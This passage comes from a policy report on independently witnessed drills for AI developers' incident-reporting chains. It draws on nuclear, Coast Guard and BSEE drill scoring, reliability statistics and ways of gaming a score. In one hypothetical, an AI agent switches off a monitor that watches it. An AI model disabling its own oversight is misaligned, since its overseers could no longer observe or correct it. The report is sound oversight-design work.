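When a company runs and logs its own drill, a regulator has only the company's word that it passed. In a *witnessed drill*, somebody independent of the tested organisation watches and records what happens. The witness can confirm that the drill took place, that nobody coached the staff and that the logged times are real.

A log can be wrong without anyone lying. A safety lead who answers a page at 18:16 may fill in the time from memory on Monday, and a controller trying to help may tell a player that a number on the sheet has changed. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore oil and gas in the United States, ran 28 unannounced spill exercises in 2018 and 2019, and its staff sometimes saw "over-coaching" (*Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises*, 2020).

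### What to watch and what to keep

A witness at the company can't tell why the regulator was slow to reply. In the invented New York drill of May 2027, the compliance manager left a voicemail at 16:08 on Saturday and the state's duty official rang back at 17:20. A second witness, at the department, could have noted when the official played the message. If it was 17:10, the department needs an alert on the duty phone. If it was 16:15 and the official then spent an hour working out whom to ask, the department needs a written procedure.

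The two witnesses should check their clocks against the same source before the drill and write the time zone next to every entry, to avoid the confusion over dates that followed the Medicare breach.

| Record | At the company | At the receiving desk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the engineer got the first card, and who knew the date | Who in the office knew the date |
| Times | Every attempt and every answer, from phone and system logs | Arrival, first opening, first action |
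| Message | The notice as sent | The notice as it arrived, and the folder it landed in |
| Acknowledgement | Who replied and what they read back | What the official wrote down and whom they told next |
| Departures from the script | Every hint, extra card or skipped step | Any sign that the desk expected the call |

The witness should read what the official wrote down as well as the notice the company sent. An official who hears that an AI agent "switched off a monitor", meaning a system that watches the agent, may write down that a computer screen went dark. The official's director would then hear about a broken screen, even though the company's copy of the notice was correct.

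The witness needs a copy of the script before the drill starts in order to spot departures from it. Anything a controller tells the players beyond what is on the cards is a hint. At US nuclear plants, an action counts as a failure if a controller coaches or prompts the person performing it, according to the reporting guideline from the industry's trade body, NEI (2013).

Witnesses can also disturb a drill. In several large BSEE exercises, operators mistook evaluators for players, which caused delays. BSEE now keeps the roles of evaluator, player and controller separate, and has considered giving them vests or badges. In an AI drill, most of the work happens by phone, so a witness can tell each player once that they won't answer questions, and otherwise listen silently. An auditor sitting with the on-call engineer on a Friday evening would reveal that a drill is coming, so the witness should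 join after the first page and get the time of that page from the paging system.

### The nuclear drill indicator

American nuclear plants have the most detailed public scheme for scoring drills. NRC inspectors evaluate each site's exercise every two years and check whether the plant's critiques of its own drills catch the mistakes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the state and local authorities that receive the plant's reports. Between exercises, plants score themselves and submit the figures every quarter, and NRC inspectors verify them, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators* page.

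The score covers classifying an emergency at the right level, notifying the state or local authorities, and recommending measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. Each occasion for one of these actions is called an "opportunity".

score = timely and accurate actions ÷ all opportunities, over the previous eight quarters

"Timely" means that each action is done within 15 minutes. For a notification, the 15 minutes run from the classification or recommendation to contact with the first responsible agency. "Accurate" means that the form correctly states details such as the class of emergency, the wind, whether radiation is escaping and whether the event is a drill. Declaring a general emergency, the highest class, creates four opportunities: the classification, the recommendation and a notification of each.

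In a worked example in NEI's guideline, a plant succeeds on 75 of 84 opportunities and scores 89.3%. In one quarter it succeeds on only 8 of 12, and that result stays in its score for two years.

| Band | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% or more | The plant corrects its own problems under routine inspection |
| White | Below 90% | The NRC adds oversight of the corrections |
| Yellow | Below 70% | The NRC gets involved in the corrections |

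There is no red band, because the NRC prefers to judge performance that bad by inspection.

Suppose a crew declares an emergency at 10:00 and first reaches the county at 10:17. The classification counts as a success, but the notification counts as a failure because it was late, even if the form is perfect. The plant must name the scored drills in advance and can't exclude a result for being poor. If the crew repeats an error from the first form in its follow-up messages, the error counts once. If the crew fails to recognise the emergency, that also counts as one failure, because the notification depends on the classification.

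A typical plant has about 60 opportunities a year, so one missed notification lowers its two-year score by less than a point. The plant would have to miss 13 out of 120 to leave the green band.

An AI regulator should not copy three of these rules. A developer that doesn't recognise an incident won't report it, so it should fail the whole drill. The nuclear clock stops when the plant reaches the first agency, but an AI developer may have to report the same incident to five or six. Plants may also have a colleague play the state official, so a plant can score 100% without anyone at the state answering a call. The nuclear lines are tested separately every month, but AI developers are not required to run such tests.

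### How much a green score tells

The statistical basis for the 90% threshold is weak. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), staff reviewed reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and estimated 1,410 opportunities with 51 failures, a success rate of 96%. They counted an action as a success if the inspector had reported no problem with it. They then took the square root of the success rate, 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation. Subtracting this from the success rate gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%.

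The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. For 120 opportunities and a 96.4% success rate, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the threshold is nearly four standard deviations below the average. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and the spread would be wider if they clustered in one bad drill. Even so, the threshold is lenient. A plant with a true success rate of 92%, which fails more than twice as often as average, would still be rated green in about five out of six two-year periods.

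King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that every indicator that left the green band from 2015 to 2024 involved sudden disturbances in a reactor's operation. So no plant's drill score fell below 90%, the bottom of the green band, in those ten years. But a plant that performed only as well as the 1990s average would have less than one chance in 1,000 of falling below 90% in a given two-year period. A decade of green scores therefore rules out a collapse in drill performance at any plant, but it is poor evidence that plants have improved.

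An early test gave the indicator some support. When the NRC tried it on data from 70 plants, the plants it picked out were generally those whose emergency preparedness was already known to be getting worse. Other safety figures have also improved since 2000. King reports that emergency reactor shutdowns, a figure plants can't easily manipulate, have roughly halved.

The NRC has responded to the good record by reducing its inspections. King proposed that inspectors evaluate drills and verify the drill figures every two years instead of every year, because yearly inspections had found no significant problems. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner framework that, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. In April they also decided that by 2028 the plants, not the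 NRC, will lead the mock attacks that test plant security, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### The Coast Guard's unannounced exercises

In an unannounced Coast Guard exercise, the ship or facility must make its notifications and deploy equipment for a small spill. Floating barriers must be in the water within one hour and skimmers within two. Equipment left on the dock does not count, but officials may allow extra time because of conditions that day.

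Federal rules limit these exercises to four per area each year, as quoted in ECM's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises (GIUE)* (2012), a notice to tanker operators. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets quotas totalling about 140 exercises for the year to September 2026. The operator normally gets a results letter within ten business days. If an operator fails, retesting it that year doesn't count towards the local quota.

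The Coast Guard reports the exercises to the Department of Homeland Security as a performance measure, but the public orders that set the quotas give no pass or failure rate. Some individual results are public. The Coast Guard described a 2024 exercise in Guam as satisfactory, and one of its officers compared such exercises to pop quizzes. BSEE publishes lessons from exercises but no scores.

Those lessons are more useful than a green band to someone repairing a reporting chain. In some exercises, response team members let the notification call go to voicemail because they mistook the unfamiliar number for spam. BSEE also advised operators to keep accurate lists of the people authorised to run a response, and to state clearly in their plans which state offices they must notify. An AI regulator could publish the share of drills that met the deadline and an anonymous list of what went wrong.

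One Coast Guard rule is risky to copy. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY25* (2024), a vessel that passes is exempt from another Coast Guard exercise for 36 months. The exemption rewards good operators and frees officials to test others. But at the illustrative failure rate used earlier, a phone number that works when the vessel passes has a 45% chance of no longer working three years later. Ship operators must also run quarterly drills, which should catch such faults inside the company, but a developer with no such duty would lack that protection.

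### What a run of passes proves

If a company's reporting chain delivers a report on time with probability R, it passes all of n independent drills with probability Rⁿ. A chain that is 95% reliable has just under a 5% chance of passing 59 drills in a row (0.95⁵⁹). A company that passes all 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that its chain is at least 95% reliable, because a less reliable chain would rarely pass them all. At one drill a quarter, 59 drills take nearly 15 years.

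For a shorter run, the lowest reliability that the passes support is the value of R for which Rⁿ = 0.05.

| Passes in a row | Time at one a quarter | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 47% |
| 8 | 2 years | 69% |
| 20 | 5 years | 86% |
| 29 | 7¼ years | 90% |
| 59 | 14¾ years | 95% |

A chain that loses nearly one report in three could still pass eight drills in a row. Showing 95% reliability takes 59 drills if none fail and 93 if one does, which is more than 23 years of quarterly drills. By then most of the staff, phone numbers and laws would have changed, so the early results would no longer apply to the current chain.

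### Learning more from few drills

Counting each hand-off as a separate test doesn't help by itself. Eight drills with four hand-offs each give 32 passes, which support 91% reliability per hand-off, but four hand-offs at 91% give 69% for the whole chain, the same figure as before. Practising the easy-to-test hand-offs on their own does help. A company that sends a test page to the safety lead every week will have 59 results in just over a year.

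Recording how long each drill took gives more information than recording only whether it passed. Suppose that in eight drills the lawyer took 6, 4, 9, 5, 14, 7, 18 and 11 hours, against a limit of 20. She passed all eight, but two were close. If her times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases, she would exceed 20 hours about 4% of the time, or perhaps 8% after allowing for so few measurements. The eight passes alone could not rule out a failure rate of 31%. However, the estimate depends on the choice of curve and doesn't account for a different kind of delay, such as a lawyer waiting until Monday for outside counsel.

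A third source of evidence is near misses, which are hand-offs that worked but might easily have failed. The company should define them before the drill, for example as any hand-off that used more than three quarters of its time, needed a number that wasn't on the sheet, or succeeded only on a second attempt. Near misses are more common than failures, so a change for the worse shows up in them sooner. The company should log them but leave them out of the score, because nobody knows how many near misses in AI reporting correspond to one lost report, and staff will stop mentioning them if managers hold them against anyone.

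### Gaming the score

A plant that writes its own scenarios can make them easy. NEI's guideline lets plants decide before an exercise which opportunities will count, and one example it gives is leaving out an improvised recommendation for people more than ten miles away. Deciding in advance stops a plant from discarding a result it dislikes, but not from excluding a question it expects to get wrong. In an AI developer's drill, a witness could draw the scenario from a sealed set that the company has not seen and that includes awkward cases from real incidents.

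The NRC recognised that a plant could get a high score by using the same few people every year after numerous "dress rehearsals", with only the final performance counted. It addressed this with a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have recently taken part in drills, with a threshold of 80%. A developer can do the same by tracking how many people on its on-call rota have been players in a drill in the past two years.

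Plants can also schedule extra drills to raise a falling score. If the plant in NEI's example ran one more full drill with eight perfect actions, its score would rise from 75 out of 84 to 83 out of 92, or 90.2%, and return to green. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the score less meaningful and discussed capping the number of opportunities. The agency decided against a cap, reasoning that the aim is skilled staff and that extra drills produce them.

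That reply is right about the staff, but after a burst of practice the score no longer estimates how the plant performs on an ordinary day. A regulator can keep the incentive to practise and still estimate ordinary performance by asking for two figures, one for all drills and one for unannounced, witnessed drills only.

A warning to the regulator's desk about the drill is harder to detect, because the regulator's own staff may want to look good. A witness can compare how quickly the desk opened the drill message and ordinary messages that month. If it opened the drill message in four minutes and the others took a day, somebody had probably warned the desk.

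Some limits on a drill's difficulty have good reasons. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017) forbids local units from running several exercises at once to strain a shared clean-up contractor, because such testing is outside the service's authority. These exercises therefore don't show whether the contractor could handle several incidents at once. AI reporting has a similar gap. If one flaw affected several developers, they would all call the same state office at once, and no single company's drill would show whether the office could cope. The office would have to organise a joint exercise itself.

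When every company scores above the threshold for years, the regulator should change the test. It could raise the threshold, shorten the time allowed or publish median times instead of bands. Companies will object that this punishes success. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare, but publishing the old and new measures side by side for a year or two would solve that problem.

### Who could witness AI developers' drills

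The state offices that receive reports are well placed to witness drills because they have legal authority and no financial tie to the developer. But they would also be judging their own handling of the reports. The nuclear scheme avoids this by having different agencies judge the sending and receiving ends. Developers may also choose easy scenarios if the witness could later fine them.

Government witnesses are not always available either. The NRC missed its target for completing routine inspections in 2025, partly because of the government shutdown late in the year, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. Coast Guard staff used to check in person some of the equipment listed in ships' salvage and firefighting plans. They stopped in 2014, when a new rule raised the number of plans from about 600 to 3,000, and later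 switched to written tests. By December 2019 they had tested 71 plans, about 2% of the total, according to *Vessel Response Plans*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. All four industry representatives GAO asked said the written checks gave little assurance about real emergencies.

Outside auditors, which the White House accord promised, are the second candidate. They could work on a Saturday night, sign confidentiality agreements and charge the developer instead of the taxpayer. But if the developer also chooses them, they have a reason to be lenient. Because the accord is voluntary, a regulator that relied on it would have no remedy if a company narrowed what its auditor could see.

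Government AI institutes, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, understand AI systems better than a state emergency office does, and staff may speak more freely to a body that can't penalise them. The institutes may have less experience with emergency communications. Some also receive incident reports, and an institute should not witness a drill in which it is a recipient.

| Witness | Independence | Skill | Confidentiality | Cost |
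|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving regulator | High towards the developer, low towards its own desk | Knows the law and the desk | Public-records exemption may not cover drill logs | Public; competes with other inspections |
| Outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Good with records and clocks | Contract | Developer pays |
| Government AI institute | High, unless it receives the reports | Strong on AI, weaker on emergency channels | Government rules; needs an agreement | Public; few staff |

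Members of the public can also observe drills. Staff of the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, an Alaskan body that monitors oil-spill preparedness, wrote 25 reports on exercises and training in 2023, up from 15 the year before, according to its *2023 Annual Drill Monitoring Report*. But the council wrote in 2026 that many of the concerns it has noted over the years have stayed the same. Secrecy would be a further obstacle for AI drills, since scenarios may reveal how a company monitors its models.

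The most practical arrangement is probably for an auditor approved by the regulator to watch the company while someone from an AI institute or another agency watches the receiving desk. They would witness one drill a year for each developer, at an hour they choose, and the company would run its other quarterly drills alone. If each of 15 developers needed two witnesses for three days, including preparation and writing up, that would take 90 working days a year, less than half of one full-time job.

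### A one-page scoring sheet

The sheet below uses the time limits from the New York company's map. The last column shows scores for the invented May drill, as if a witness had sat at each end.

| Item | Standard | May 2027 drill |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No player knew the hour | Pass |
| Recognition | Engineer raises the incident within 1 hour | Pass, 4 minutes |
| Engineer to safety lead | 1 hour | Pass, 12 minutes |
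| Safety lead to lawyer or deputy | 3 hours | Near miss: 94 minutes, with a dead number on the sheet |
| Lawyer to compliance manager | 20 hours, then file anyway | Pass; delay scripted, so leave it out of the timing data |
| Manager to official | Before 22:00 on Saturday | Pass, 17:20, by the fallback |
| Content | Official reads back the drill number and main facts | Pass |
| Onward hand-off | Official would tell a superior the same day | Fault at the department: Monday |
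| Coaching | None | Pass |
| Closing | Everyone contacted confirms that the drill is over | Fault: no entry in the log |
| Records | Times from both ends agree within 2 minutes | Pass |

A drill fails if nobody recognises the incident, if no responsible official has the notice by the deadline, if anyone coaches a player, or if the times from either end are missing. Otherwise it passes, with any faults and near misses listed under the result. The May drill passed with two faults and one near miss. The witnesses sign the sheet before they leave, and the company may add comments but not change entries.

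After a failure or a fault, these rules apply:

1. The original result stays on the record, whatever happens later.
2. The company corrects dead numbers and wrong addresses the same day, everywhere they appear.
3. The witnesses send a written result within ten business days. For every other fault, the company names one person to fix it and a date.
4. If the failure means that a real report might not get through, the company tells the receiving office at once and agrees on a temporary channel.
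5. The company repeats the failed hand-off within 30 days, and the whole chain within 90, unannounced, with different players and a new scenario.
6. The repeat does not replace the next scheduled drill.
7. If the same hand-off fails twice, the company removes it or adds an independent fallback, because more training has probably stopped helping.

The number of times to retest a hand-off depends on the fault. One successful call shows that a dead number now works, but an intermittent fault needs many more tests. If a lawyer misses her time limit one time in five, she has an 80% chance of meeting it in the next drill even if nothing has changed. The company would need 14 passes in a row to be 95% confident that she had improved. It can run these tests in a few weeks by sending her short practice cases at odd hours and timing her answers.
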